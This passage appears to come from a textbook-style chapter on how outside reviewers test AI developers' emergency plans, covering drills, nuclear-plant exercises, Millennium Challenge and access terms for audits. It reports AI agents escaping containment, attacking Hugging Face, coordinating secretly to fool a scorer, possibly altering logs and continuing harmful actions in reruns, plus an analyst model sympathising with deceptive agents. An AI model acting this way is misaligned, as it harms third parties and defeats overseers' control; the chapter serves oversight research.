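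The objection to JPMorgan's plan also applies to AI companies' plans. A company might have one plan for a stolen model and another for a failed safeguard, each relying on the same six security engineers. Both plans could look adequately staffed until the two events happened together. A reviewer should add up what all the plans would need if they were used at once, and ask which outside parties, such as a cloud provider, could withhold something the company depends on.

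Banking's numbers are harder to transfer to AI. Frame and colleagues could use a database covering about 40 million active mortgages, but AI developers have no comparable record. Even OFHEO's large sample misled it once lending practices had changed, and AI models change much faster than mortgages. Banks also keep accounts under common rules, so 8 percent capital means roughly the same thing at all 32 banks. AI companies have no agreed measure of how much danger their safeguards can absorb, so a reviewer who gave a developer a "safety ratio" of 8 percent would be claiming more precision than the evidence supports.

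Most reviewers of AI developers lack a bank supervisor's powers. Supervisors can demand data, post examiners inside a bank and restrict its business if it doesn't fix a plan. METR could point out the flaws in Anthropic's employee survey, but it could not make the company run a better one before releasing its next model.

The dispute over disclosure is sharper for AI developers. A developer that knows the exact test can train its model or tune its filters to pass, and the improvement may not extend beyond that test. But if the whole method is secret, outsiders can't notice a worst case as mild as OFHEO's. Reviewers could publish the method and past scenarios while holding back the next one. For example, they could tell a company that they will test its shutdown plan this year without saying which night they will call.

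## Exercises, drills and real emergencies

An unannounced phone call at night is about the smallest exercise a reviewer can run. It tests whether staff can reach the authorised person at any hour, as the hypothetical shutdown plan assumes. Reviewers can't learn this from reading documents. Many other claims about how an organisation will respond to an emergency can also be checked only when someone has to act.

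### From a discussion to a live drill

In a *tabletop exercise*, staff talk through a simulated emergency without operating real systems. The US government held its first one on AI security incidents in June 2024. According to HS Today's *CISA, JCDC, Government and Industry Partners Conduct AI Tabletop Exercise*, the federal cybersecurity agency CISA brought more than 50 experts from government and industry to a Microsoft building in Virginia. They spent four hours on a simulated incident involving an AI system, working out how they would cooperate and what information they would share.

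A tabletop exercise is cheap and quickly exposes disagreements about who is in charge. It tests speed poorly, because participants describe their actions instead of carrying them out. Saying "I'd phone the head of security" takes two seconds, and the head of security is already at the table. In a real emergency, that person might take much longer to reach.

In a *functional exercise*, people work at their usual desks and respond to simulated alerts. They have to find the right document and make the calls, but they don't touch real systems. In a *live drill*, they operate the real controls, such as by cutting off a model that is running a harmless task. Only a live drill can show that the cutoff works, but it can also cause an outage, so it makes sense for a company to resolve obvious confusions in a tabletop discussion first.

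### Designing a drill for the shutdown plan

The reviewer first chooses an assumption to test. Two candidates from the ranking of the shutdown plan's assumptions are that staff can reach the authorised person within 15 minutes and that this person will agree to a shutdown at once. The reviewer should write down beforehand what would count as failure, because otherwise people will find reasons afterwards to accept a bad result.

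The timing of the drill matters. The plan fails at night, which is a third of every day, so a drill at a random hour has a two-in-three chance of missing the problem. Even four random drills would all miss it about one time in five:

(2/3)⁴ ≈ 0.20

A single drill at three in the morning would find it immediately. Random timing is better for finding weaknesses that nobody suspects yet.

Participating staff should know that the company holds drills, but not the date or the scenario. A few *controllers* need to know both so that they can stop the drill if it starts to do damage or a real emergency begins. They also introduce complications, such as an unanswered call to the first phone number, or a research manager who calls to say that the model is two hours from finishing an expensive job. Each complication should test an assumption in the plan, because adding trouble for its own sake only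 shows that people do worse when more things go wrong.

Observers then time each step separately. Here are some invented results:

| Step | Plan | Drill |
|---|---|---|
| Monitoring raises the alert | At once | 20 minutes |
| Staff review it | 30 minutes | 35 minutes |
| Staff reach the authorised person | 15 minutes | 70 minutes |
| The authorised person decides | At once | 55 minutes |
| Engineers cut off access | 15 minutes | 20 minutes |
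| Total | 1 hour | 3 hours 20 minutes |

The company finished within its four-hour limit and could report a success, but its margin shrank from three hours to 40 minutes. The company spent 110 of the 140 extra minutes finding one person and waiting for a decision, so a faster switch would save almost no time.

Each problem then needs an owner and a deadline, and the step that went wrong needs to be run again. Otherwise, people can identify a problem accurately in a drill and still not act on it, as happened with Exercise Cygnus.

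### How American nuclear plants do it

The United States tightened its rules on nuclear emergency planning after the Three Mile Island accident of 1979, and outsiders have long evaluated emergency exercises at its nuclear power plants. Under Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) rules, as revised in 2011, each plant holds a major exercise every two years. NRC inspectors evaluate the company's response, and the Federal Emergency Management Agency evaluates the state and local authorities, who would have to warn or evacuate nearby residents.

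Operators usually work in a replica of their control room, where simulated instruments show a fault getting worse. Once the readings indicate an emergency, the operators have 15 minutes to recognise it and declare one of four levels, then another 15 minutes to notify the state and local authorities. The plant specifies in advance which readings correspond to which level, so an evaluator can tell exactly when the first 15 minutes began and whether the declaration was right. The NRC also tracks how often each plant completes these steps correctly and on time, and a score below 90 percent over two years brings extra scrutiny.

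For a long time, exercises at nuclear plants simulated a fault that worsened by stages until the plant released radiation, because otherwise the local authorities would have had little to practise. Responders learned to expect this, so the 2011 rules require each plant to vary its scenarios over an eight-year cycle. The scenarios must include an attack on the site, an emergency that starts at or quickly reaches one of the two highest levels, and an event with little or no release.

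The company's self-critique after an exercise may be the most useful feature for AI developers. The company has to criticise its own performance, and the inspectors compare its criticism with what they saw. They normally take no further action if the company finds and corrects its own mistake, but they can hold it against the company if it overlooks an important one. Managers therefore have a reason to look hard for failures, which is unusual when outsiders assess performance.

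The exercises have limits. The company writes the scenario, though it must submit it to the NRC at least 60 days ahead, and staff generally know the date. A good result is weak evidence of who would turn up in an unexpected emergency, and plants test that with separate call-in drills. Practice also doesn't help much if the plant's plans omit the event that eventually happens, as TEPCO's did with the tsunami.

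### Changing the rules at Millennium Challenge

Organisers can also spoil an exercise while it is running. The best-known case is Millennium Challenge, which Micah Zenko describes in *Red Team* (2015). The US military held this $250 million exercise in July and August 2002 to test new ideas about warfare that relied on American forces knowing far more than their enemy and acting faster. About 13,500 people took part, some in simulations and some in the field.

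Paul Van Riper, a retired Marine general, commanded the enemy side. He sent orders by motorcycle courier instead of by radio, which left the Americans little to intercept. When their fleet approached, he attacked first with missiles and small boats, sinking 19 ships in the simulation, including an aircraft carrier.

The controllers brought the ships back. This was defensible, because thousands of real troops were waiting and had limited time to practise landings. Defenders of the exercise have also argued that the simulation put the fleet unrealistically close to shore. But the controllers then told Van Riper to switch on his air-defence radars, which let American forces find and destroy them, and not to shoot at aircraft bringing in troops. He gave up command of the enemy side partway through the exercise. The military's own report later acknowledged that the controllers had restricted the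 enemy until the outcome was scripted.

Restoring the fleet allowed people to practise the next stage. The order about the radars was worse. The exercise was meant to test the assumption that American forces could find a hidden enemy, and the controllers protected that assumption by making the enemy stop hiding.

If nobody answers the phone at four in the morning during a shutdown drill, and the engineers are still waiting to try the switch, the organiser could reasonably continue the drill as if someone had answered. The record should still show that the plan failed at that step, with the time and the reason for continuing.

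### What AI developers have promised

OpenAI promised drills in the first version of its safety framework, in December 2023. Its Safety Advisory Group was to call for them, and the framework recommended at least one a year. The company wanted to practise its default responses to fast-moving emergencies and test them against the pressures of its business and culture. The April 2025 version dropped the drills. It kept the advisory group and allowed for outsiders to stress-test safeguards, but such tests don't show what staff would do if a safeguard failed.

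In June 2026, weeks before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, the company's on-call staff saw an alert and decided that the evaluation could continue, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published that August, sets a time limit, which the 2023 framework lacked. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes after its monitoring detects worrying activity. If the alert is of the highest priority, the safety, security and research teams have 30 minutes to show conclusively that it is false. Otherwise, they are expected to pause the activity.

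This sensibly puts the burden of proof on continuing, since doubt leads to a pause. The company also says it is investing in continuous tests of its barriers against simulated attacks, but it does not commit in the same document to rehearsing the pause. In 2023 OpenAI had promised to practise without setting a target time, and by August 2026 it had a target time but no promise to practise.

Anthropic's policy has changed in a similar direction. Version 2, which took effect in October 2024, committed the company to write procedures and run exercises for three kinds of incident: a pause in training after a model reached a danger threshold, a security breach involving a model's weights, and a severe weakness in a deployed model. Version 3.4, from July 2026, lists eight governance commitments, and readiness exercises are not among them. The list includes the Responsible Scaling Officer, a channel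 for staff to report breaches of the policy, and the roughly annual third-party check on procedure.

Anthropic may well still run exercises, and it says it deals with some legal requirements in separate documents. But a checker could have asked for evidence of the exercises under version 2, and has no reason to when working from the new list.

Z.ai reported a live drill in both the 2025 and 2026 editions of the Future of Life Institute's survey. In 2025 the institute also looked for published plans for controlling a misbehaving model at eight companies, and found only an early sketch from Google DeepMind. Without a published scenario or timings, Z.ai's answers show only that some kind of drill took place. A company that spent an afternoon on an easy scenario could give the same answer as one that failed a hard scenario and fixed the causes.

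### Rehearsing the political reaction

In October 2026 the Axios article *AI companies plot "day after" scenarios for public revolt* (Curi, 2026) reported that executives at Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI companies were privately working through what would follow a catastrophe, most likely a cyberattack that cuts off banking, the internet, or even power and water. Many industry insiders told Axios they expected a major event within six to 12 months.

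In most of the planning that Curi describes, the companies were preparing for a public and political revolt. Their planners assumed that Democrats would move quickly to shut AI down but would find it hard, partly because the economy depends so heavily on AI investment. The work included red-teaming worst-case scenarios but focused mainly on educating members of Congress, so that the companies could influence any laws that followed.

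OpenAI told Axios that its teams hold "preparedness exercises" on a range of scenarios, possibly including technical ones. Anthropic declined to comment. Curi does not mention any outside reviewer, timings or test of whether anyone could stop a model.

Planning for the political aftermath is reasonable, because a government that has to act quickly will need people who understand the technology. But a company can do this well and still be unable to stop its own model at night. Like Exercise Cygnus, the scenario also starts too late for anyone to practise prevention. An outside reviewer would want to know who attended. If the sessions included executives and lobbyists but not the engineers on call, they tested the plan for handling the politics rather than the plan for stopping the model.

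### OpenAI's pause in September 2026

A month after publishing its new standard, OpenAI had to stop a model in a real incident. On 20 September an agent in training, which OpenAI meant to keep off the internet, found a way to send questions to a public chatbot. Business Standard's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026) quotes the company's unusually clear account of the plan's assumptions. OpenAI's safety case had assumed that the model could not reach the live internet and that monitoring would catch any attempt that succeeded.

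The first assumption was false. The second held up in this instance, since an alert came within 15 minutes and a person acknowledged it three minutes later, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026). The run should then have stopped automatically, but it didn't. Staff were confused about whether to stop it themselves, and someone did so about two and a half hours after the acknowledgement.

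| Step | August standard | 20 September |
|---|---|---|
| Alert | Within 30 minutes | Within 15 minutes |
| A person acknowledges it | No separate limit | 3 minutes later |
| Activity stops | Within 30 minutes unless staff can show the alert is false | About 2 hours 30 minutes after the acknowledgement |

In total, the response took about 168 minutes:

15 + 3 + 150 = 168

Detection took half the time allowed, but stopping the run took about five times as long as the August limit. That limit applies only to the highest-priority alerts. If this alert had a lower priority, OpenAI did not break its own rules, but those rules allowed a model with unauthorised internet access to keep running for hours.

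OpenAI called the incident much less severe than some earlier ones, and nothing suggests that the delay did serious harm. The same delay would matter far more if the model were attacking another company. A live drill could have found the fault with little effort. Someone could have planted a false alert on a harmless run in August, then checked whether the run stopped and whether the people on duty knew what to do when it kept going.

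The company's later review also weakened the assumption about monitoring. Mediafax's *OpenAI suspendă activitățile de antrenare ale celor mai avansate modele AI* reports that OpenAI found other cases in which agents had reached outside services, and that its monitoring had rated some of them as less serious than expected. In some cases, the agent had failed to get the information it was trying to get, and the alert was taken to mean that it had not got out at all. OpenAI revised its procedures for intervening.

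The wider pause tested whether OpenAI would accept a major disruption to its work, and it did. The company stopped the affected run and then halted other training and evaluation of its most capable models. Accounts of the scope differ slightly. *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped* (Kahn, 2026) quotes an OpenAI employee as saying that all use of those models had stopped, whereas the company's report said that only their use with tools had stopped. A reviewer would need to resolve such a discrepancy before judging whether a pause was complete.

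Condon (2026) reports in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* that the pause was OpenAI's second in three months and that the company expected to need more. OpenAI said it would restart only once it was confident in its additional safeguards. Before restarting, it had teams of AI agents try to escape from its research environments. They found ways out, and OpenAI fixed the weaknesses and improved its monitoring and shutdown systems. Training resumed on 1 October, according to the Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. The 11 days are counted from the incident, though the public learned of the pause only on 25 September.

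OpenAI set the conditions for restarting training and decided when it had met them. In a separate review earlier in the year, METR and Redwood Research had looked at part of OpenAI's internal monitoring. OpenAI told them it had since patched every weakness that affected the safeguards it was using, but the two organisations said they had not verified the fixes, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). A nuclear plant that did badly enough in an exercise might have to repeat it in front of inspectors. The nearest equivalent for OpenAI would be for an outsider to plant an alert and time how long the company now takes to stop a training run.

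### Preparing for a loss of control

Many proposals for AI emergencies concern a *loss of control*, in which people can no longer effectively direct or stop an AI system. Somani and colleagues at RAND found in 2025 that developers had no clear thresholds for when such an incident should trigger an emergency response. They recommended that companies define how staff escalate warnings and test this in regular exercises. The confusion at OpenAI a year later shows why companies need to set the threshold first. Evaluators can say that a nuclear operator declared an emergency four minutes late only because the plant has defined what an emergency is.

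Zhang, Kodama and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China*, describe official Chinese guidelines from September 2025 that sort security incidents involving generative AI into ten categories and four levels of severity. The guidelines also call for companies to assess their own responses afterwards. Zhang and colleagues focus on prevention, which they compare to fire-resistant building codes rather than fire escapes.

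Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), at the evaluator Apollo Research, rank loss-of-control events by how much harm they do and how hard they are to stop. Their mildest category, "deviation", covers events that are fairly easy to contain. "Bounded" loss of control causes great damage and is difficult but possible to contain. "Strict" loss of control is permanent and includes human extinction. OpenAI's September incident was at most a deviation. The agent was looking for an answer to a question and made no reported attempt to avoid being stopped, so the episode is weak evidence of how the company would cope with a model that resisted.

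Such a model would need a different kind of exercise. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) distinguishes accidents from incidents in which an AI system deliberately works against the people trying to control it. For accidents, it recommends "circuit-breakers", automatic stops installed in advance, like the rules that halt trading on a stock exchange. A reviewer can test one by tripping it. For deliberate incidents, it proposes a planned series of increasingly drastic measures, from isolating the system to shutting down networks and, at the extreme, power supplies. Somebody has to authorise each step and accept the damage it does.

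To rehearse that, the organisers would need a person or team to play the AI system with the freedom Van Riper was supposed to have. They would also need the officials who would give the orders in a real emergency, as in Proud Prophet, where the chairman of the Joint Chiefs could take part. Gruetzemacher argues that leaders are more likely to order a shutdown if they know its side effects will be manageable. An exercise could test this by giving the same officials two versions of the decision, one with working backups for hospitals and food supplies and one without.

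The exercise should also continue after the shutdown. Gruetzemacher separates containing a system from removing the threat, because lifting the restrictions too early brings back the original danger. OpenAI faced a mild form of this problem in September and decided not to resume training the model involved. In a drill, the controllers could give the team incomplete evidence that the fault is fixed, have a customer demand access, and see who agrees to switch the model back on.

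Gruetzemacher leaves detection out of the framework and says a response should still work even if detection is poor. The alerts that OpenAI misread suggest it might not, because staff won't respond to an escape they believe has failed. A drill should therefore begin with the ambiguous signal staff would see in a real emergency, and leave them to work out that there is one.

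## What reviewers are allowed to see

An outside reviewer needs the developer's permission to plant a false alert and time the response, or even to read the call logs from the last real alert. The reviewer's possible conclusions therefore depend on what the developer agrees to show. The table shows what five kinds of access would add to a review of one assumption in the invented shutdown plan, that staff can reach the authorised person within 15 minutes.

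| Access | What the reviewer can check | What the reviewer takes on trust |
|---|---|---|
| Public documents | Whether the stated reasons support the conclusion | That the company left out nothing important |
| Unredacted report | The 15-minute figure and the reasoning behind it | That the figure comes from real calls |
| Internal records and interviews | Logs of past calls, and whether staff remember them the same way | That the logs are complete |
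| Work on the premises | Gaps in the logs, by asking for more and questioning whoever compiled them | Anything outside the agreed questions |
| Experiments | Whether someone answers at three in the morning | That a real emergency would go the same way |

Developers don't always grant these levels of access in order. A reviewer may be allowed to test a model without seeing any company records, or to spend days at the developer's offices without being able to test the model.

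### Four levels of assurance

Two reviewers can reach the same conclusion after seeing very different amounts of evidence, so readers need a way to tell how much each one saw. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels for this. At the lower levels, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them and can draw conclusions mainly about one system. At the higher levels, they assume less and examine the whole organisation, including how it makes decisions about safety.

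Level 1 matches the best practice of January 2026, and Brundage and colleagues recommend it as a baseline for all frontier AI. At level 2, auditors need more non-public information and rely less on the company's statements. Brundage and colleagues want the most advanced developers to reach this level soon. They consider levels 3 and 4 beyond current methods. At level 4, auditors could rule out that the company had deceived them about anything important.

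Most reviews so far are a long way from that. The levels are still useful because they make a reviewer state how much of a favourable finding depends on the company's honesty and competence.

### Reviewing Claude Mythos 5.1 from public evidence

Anthropic concluded that its model Claude Mythos 5.1 could not replace the rare specialists a well-resourced team would need to develop a new chemical or biological weapon. An outside group reviewed this finding using only what Anthropic had published. It agreed that the model was unlikely to have crossed that threshold but found the evidence thinner than it should have been.

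Much of the finding depended on the judgement of a few experts, possibly fewer than ten. Only three had given feedback on how much the model could help with chemical weapons. The group also questioned an automated test in which the model had a computing budget of about $50, while the human participants had two or three hours each. Such specialists cost $150 to $250 an hour, and the group estimated that the people had two to ten times the model's resources.

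The size of that allowance may have affected the result, because models often do better on hard problems when they can work for longer. Anthropic could check this cheaply, since ten times the allowance would cost about $500. The group could only point out the possible weakness, because it had neither the test nor any results showing how the score changed with a larger allowance.

Anthropic had given outsiders a near-final version of the model to assess other dangers, such as autonomous behaviour, but disclosed no outside assessment of this danger. At a minimum, the group wanted a third party to see all the non-public data behind the decision and get answers to follow-up questions.

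### What an unredacted report leaves out

A reviewer who reads the full text of a risk report can check whether the redacted passages hide a weakness, as METR did in its reviews of Anthropic. But the full text may omit evidence that the report relies on. For METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026), Anthropic had no specific redactions for METR to comment on, yet the risk report relied substantially on evidence it did not include, including internal research tests and monitoring for signs of faster progress.

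Samples of the underlying data let a reviewer check whether the company has described its results fairly, as long as the company didn't pick only the examples that support its description. In its first review, METR (2025) received some unredacted data from tests of the Claude 4 models' behaviour.

### Private material from four companies

METR had much broader access when it assessed Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI together in February and March 2026. Each company let METR use its most capable internal model and read the model's full written reasoning. Each also supplied non-public information about how it used and monitored AI. The resulting *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) covers what the companies do internally and doesn't depend on the release of any particular model.

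METR looked at whether AI agents inside these companies could start a "rogue deployment", meaning a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission. It concluded that they could plausibly start a small one but could not make it very hard to shut down. A reviewer working from public documents couldn't have tested that conclusion, because it concerns unreleased models and safeguards that outsiders never see.

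METR first wrote a private report for each company, and the company decided which of its secrets METR could disclose. The companies had no right to approve the public report. They saw a draft a week before publication, and METR made small corrections and additions in response.

METR acknowledges weaknesses in this arrangement. Any company could withdraw without public notice until the company had approved its disclosures. METR mentioned redactions only when it judged them highly relevant to its conclusions, and some interesting supporting details were removed without a note. It sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor very relevant, and it tried not to invite comparisons between the companies. A reader commented below the summary that "the evaluator needs the relationship more than the company needs the evaluation."

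Letting companies withdraw without public notice can make the published findings misleading, even if every sentence is true. Suppose six companies join and two withdraw after seeing alarming private reports. The public would read about four companies with tolerable results and not know that a third of the original group was missing. METR could prevent this by naming all the participants at the start, though some companies might then refuse to join.

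### Eleven weeks of Anthropic's data

Later in the year, METR examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* reports that METR used employee interviews and internal data supplied over about 11 weeks. The data included test scores for unreleased models. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, by thezvi, argues that public models alone could support a story of steady progress with one jump, but that the internal models rule this out.

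A reviewer with access to both records and interviews can also compare them. Employees using Anthropic's best internal model said on average that it made them about 12 times as productive, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. Benchmark scores were rising about 1.9 times as fast as before October 2025. The two figures measure different things, so they don't contradict each other, but a reviewer who had only the interviews could have greatly overestimated the speed-up.

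METR also found no significant bottleneck that would stop progress from accelerating further, but thezvi notes that Anthropic redacted the analysis of individual bottlenecks. Readers therefore have to trust METR's finding, much as METR has to trust that Anthropic supplied the right data.

### Six days at OpenAI

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing in supposed isolation found a way to communicate, and about 700 of them took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI did not know its agents were responsible until about a week later (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*).

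OpenAI then let two METR employees and one from Redwood Research investigate on its premises. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) gives the terms:

- The team spent six days on site over three visits. The original plan was for two days.
- It could investigate events between 26 June and 13 July, and almost all of its evidence dated from 7 July or later.
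- It had seven agreed questions, mostly about what the agents did, how they reasoned, and whether they cooperated or hid anything.
- It received about 1,300 records of individual agents' actions and reasoning and more than 70,000 of their messages and files, and spoke to nine OpenAI researchers.
- It could not use the main model, which accounted for about 95 percent of the agents involved.
- It analysed the records with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, using about $400,000 of free credit.
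- OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the published report.

The day before it reached the agreement, METR published its view of what such an investigation should cover. Six of the seven questions closely matched METR's, and OpenAI asked for the seventh, about whether the test itself had contributed to the behaviour. The questions did not cover three of METR's topics: whether the incident belonged to a wider pattern, whether the agents would have done worse in other circumstances, and how training had produced the behaviour.

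The agreement also excluded the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, the extent of the security breach, OpenAI's own investigation and its plans to fix the problems. Redwood Research lists the same exclusions. They cover nearly all of the half of a worst-case assumption that concerns the response. The investigators could describe in detail what had gone wrong, but they couldn't assess whether OpenAI would notice or stop it next time. In September, an automatic stop failed at OpenAI during a different incident. Nobody can know whether a broader investigation would have exposed that fault, but looking for it was outside the scope of this one.

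### Why the extra visits mattered

The team first worked with about 285 records that OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. This is a sensible way to find the worst conduct quickly, but it can't show how common that conduct was, and it misses anything the company didn't think to search for. After the team pointed out these limits, OpenAI invited it back and supplied an overlapping set of 1,196 records from a simpler search for agents that had used the main message board.

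The team then tested whether the new records were complete by trying to trace 100 random messages to agents in its dataset. From this it estimated that those agents were responsible for well over 95 percent of the relevant activity.

Some arithmetic shows why a random sample is so useful here. Suppose 3 percent of all messages came from agents missing from the records. A sample of 100 would fail to include any of those messages only about one time in 20:

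0.97¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05

A reviewer who traced all 100 random messages could therefore be fairly confident that less than 3 percent was missing, but would learn almost nothing from 100 messages that the company had selected. The random check covers only messages that survived in the log, and METR could not completely rule out that agents had altered the log.

More time also let the team correct mistakes. On the third visit, it learned that a word it had taken for a stage in the agents' project was an agent's name. It also found that the agents had mainly wanted to learn how an automated scorer worked so that they could fool it. According to Forlini, they had already found a way to produce the test's answers, which press accounts had commonly described as the target of the attack. A company that believed those accounts might have responded by hiding the answers better, which would not have addressed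 the agents' main motive.

### Using the suspect's model as an analyst

No team of three could have read the evidence. Many of the records ran to millions of tokens, the fragments of text that models process, each about three-quarters of a word. If every record had two million tokens, and a person read 250 words a minute, reading them all would take:

1,300 × 2,000,000 × 0.75 ÷ 250 ÷ 60 = 130,000 hours

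That is 65 years of full-time work, so the team relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, although the same model accounted for about 5 percent of the agents in the incident.

METR reports that this caused errors. While preparing one draft chart, the model missed a large amount of data, and nobody noticed for some time. It also tended to adopt the point of view of the agent whose record it was reading. In one case, the model didn't clearly state in its summary that an agent had acted deceptively, though the deception was plain. Another agent did a second review and suggested that the first had been too harsh, partly because the other agents had approved the action.

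Albergotti (2026), in *Humans can't fight AI with AI*, took the investigation as a real-world test of using AI to counter AI and thought it "came up short." Other critics objected that the method would fail when it mattered most, if the models were working together against people. METR concedes much of this. It saw no case of the model lying in its analysis, but isn't confident it would have noticed one.

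Its defence is that an investigation of this kind would have been impossible in the time available without AI. This is a convincing reason to use some model, but less so to use Sol in particular. Having another developer's model analyse even a small sample would have helped show where Sol's bias had distorted the account. If OpenAI had refused to send its records to a competitor, an open-weight model could have done this second analysis on OpenAI's own computers.

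### How much the investigation could establish

Online critics also thought the team was too small and its questions too narrow. They asked why nobody outside OpenAI had examined the earlier and later break-ins into the company's own systems. One argued that the investigators should have publicly withdrawn once they learned that the agents had been coordinating before the period under study.

The investigators' own evidence partly supports this objection. At their request, OpenAI supplied one record from 26 June, which showed agents already leaving messages for each other. OpenAI staff had also said publicly that such message boards went back to May. The investigation therefore began well after the message boards first appeared, and the investigators had only OpenAI's assurance that nothing critical was missing between late June and early July.

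If the outside team had withdrawn, though, the public would have been left with OpenAI's 37-page report, which Forlini found less technical than the one from Hugging Face and which omitted the exact instructions the agents had received. The outside team produced 91 pages, including a much fuller account of the agents' motives. It didn't see OpenAI's report before publication and had no mandate to confirm its contents, so their release on the same day doesn't mean that one report verifies the other.

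Another critic said no other industry would call a report independent if the company under investigation could redact it and decide whether to invite the investigators again. METR says OpenAI's comments led to changes of emphasis and tone as well as corrections. It also admits that it worried about discouraging other companies from inviting investigators, and that this affected its decisions. But it stands by its findings, describes OpenAI as very forthcoming, and calls the exercise an excellent precedent.

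Most of the critics' complaints are about things METR had itself disclosed, and they weaken some uses of the report more than others. The report is good evidence of what the agents did during one week in July. But it offers little help in judging whether OpenAI's next deployment plan rests on sound assumptions, because OpenAI excluded its safeguards, the causes in training and the planned fixes from the investigation.

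### What only an experiment can show

The investigators couldn't question the main model or rerun it under different conditions. OpenAI said it had deactivated and encrypted the model after the incident, and that its own researchers couldn't use it either. This is a reasonable precaution with a model that has just attacked another company, but it meant that nobody outside could test an explanation of the model's behaviour by changing one detail and rerunning it.

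An Anthropic investigation from the same summer shows how much that can matter. In July, Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which Claude models got into other organisations' systems during security tests. The models were told in their instructions that they had no internet access, but a configuration error had given them some. Because the models often wrote that they were in a simulation, Anthropic at first described the incidents as closer to operational failures than to misbehaviour by the models.

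Anthropic (2026) then reran the models from chosen points in the records after editing the evidence. If Claude Mythos 5 had gone ahead only because it thought nothing was real, stronger signs that the situation was real should have stopped it. These signs mostly did not change its behavior, even when the model acknowledged that real harm was more likely. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic now says it should not have made such strong claims about the model's beliefs based on what the model had written.

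A second model had looked more reassuring in the original incident because it stopped as soon as it identified its target as real, but in most of the reruns it carried on. A reviewer with complete, unredacted records of that incident would have seen only the run in which the model stopped, and might reasonably have concluded that it could be relied on to stop.

Experiments still depend on the large assumption that a model behaves in a test as it would outside one. Anthropic tested newer models in a simulated copy of the Mythos 5 incident, and they took harmful actions less often. Whenever they did take harmful actions, they had first stated, correctly, that their surroundings were simulated. Anthropic is therefore cautious about applying these results to real situations.

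### Anthropic's agreement with METR

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, published on 31 August, said the company planned an independent review by METR. Anthropic had signed an agreement with METR by the time it published its own assessment in September. METR would get records from outside the period of the incidents, and employees could share confidential information with it. The first term was eight weeks, extendable by mutual agreement, and Anthropic said it intended to give METR as much time as METR thought necessary.

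These terms answer several objections to the OpenAI investigation. Eight weeks contain 40 working days, compared with six days on site at OpenAI. Records from a longer period could show whether the incidents were part of a pattern. METR would also need to repeat some of the reruns to check Anthropic's explanation of the models' behaviour. Anthropic has published the full record of the Mythos 5 incident, so other researchers can at least examine that one themselves.

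Preparing evidence for an outside reviewer forces a company to ask whether the evidence is complete. Anthropic had originally searched about 141,000 records for incidents. In August, while gathering material for METR's planned review, it found a set of records that this search had missed, which contained a fourth incident, from January. It then widened the search to about 481 million records and found nothing else as serious.

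METR had published no findings on these incidents by 5 December 2026. Its November report on the speed of Anthropic's research came from a separate project.

### Good and bad reasons for withholding evidence

Developers have three main reasons for limiting access, and each justifies some limits better than others.

Trade secrets are the most common reason for withholding material. In a statement carried by ETV Bharat, Anthropic's Sam McCandlish accepted that the November redactions made METR's work harder to check, but said they protected commercial secrets and kept useful details from rivals. That is a strong reason to keep the material from the public but not from reviewers, and Anthropic did let METR see it. According to NDTV, the company was also preparing to sell shares to the public at the time, so it had a commercial interest in what investors read.

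Security is a better reason for limiting what reviewers can take away, because every organisation that holds a copy of a secret is another place to steal it from. METR disclosed in August that attackers had stolen one of its access keys for public models and had later probed its systems, though it believed they had reached nothing sensitive. A developer can reasonably insist that its most dangerous information stay on its own premises.

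The law can also prevent a developer from sharing parts of its records of an attack, which may contain a victim's data or a stranger's password. METR left out some of the search terms OpenAI had used, because they would have identified outside services that nobody had yet publicly connected with the incident. Such concerns justify removing names and passwords but would rarely justify withholding a whole record.

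None of these reasons explains a limit on the questions. OpenAI could have protected its secrets and still let the investigators ask whether its safeguards worked. It may have had a practical reason for the limit, since its staff were still investigating and a six-day visit can't cover everything. But readers should treat an excluded question differently from a redacted answer, because the reviewer at least knows what the redacted answer was.

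### Redaction statements, secure rooms and confidential annexes

METR now opens some of its reports with a *redaction summary statement*, which tells readers whether the company removed anything important to the conclusions. For the OpenAI investigation, METR stated that OpenAI had removed nothing important beyond what the report noted. For the November report on Anthropic, METR warned that key findings were missing, so readers have to rely more on METR's judgement in that case.

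The statement would be more useful if it also gave the number of redactions and their general subject, and if METR said whether the removed evidence was reassuring or alarming. Readers would then know whether the redactions make the findings look better or worse than they should. Reviewers can also paraphrase passages they aren't allowed to quote, and mark the paraphrases as such. METR's private report to OpenAI contained more than 100 direct quotations from the agents' reasoning, but OpenAI allowed only 30 in the public version. METR paraphrased some of the others and put each paraphrase in special brackets so that readers could tell its words from the agents'.

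A secure room lets reviewers read material that can't leave the building. Brundage and colleagues suggest showing the most sensitive information to only part of an audit team, on site and under a strict confidentiality agreement, but those few people then can't discuss what they saw with colleagues who might spot a mistake. Brundage and colleagues also suggest having AI systems summarise information that is too sensitive to share directly. After the trouble with GPT-5.6 Sol, a reviewer should accept such summaries only with the right to compare a random sample with the originals.

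A *confidential annex* contains the evidence that a company has removed from the public version. Brundage and colleagues propose sending full audit reports to the company's board and executives, and in some cases to regulators. This keeps the evidence available to people who can act on it. Few regulators could otherwise demand it, because most access to AI developers still depends on the developer's invitation. But directors may be no better than the public at spotting a flaw in an analysis of research bottlenecks, so at least one recipient should be a technical expert who took no part in the review and is allowed to say publicly whether the annex supports the review's conclusions.

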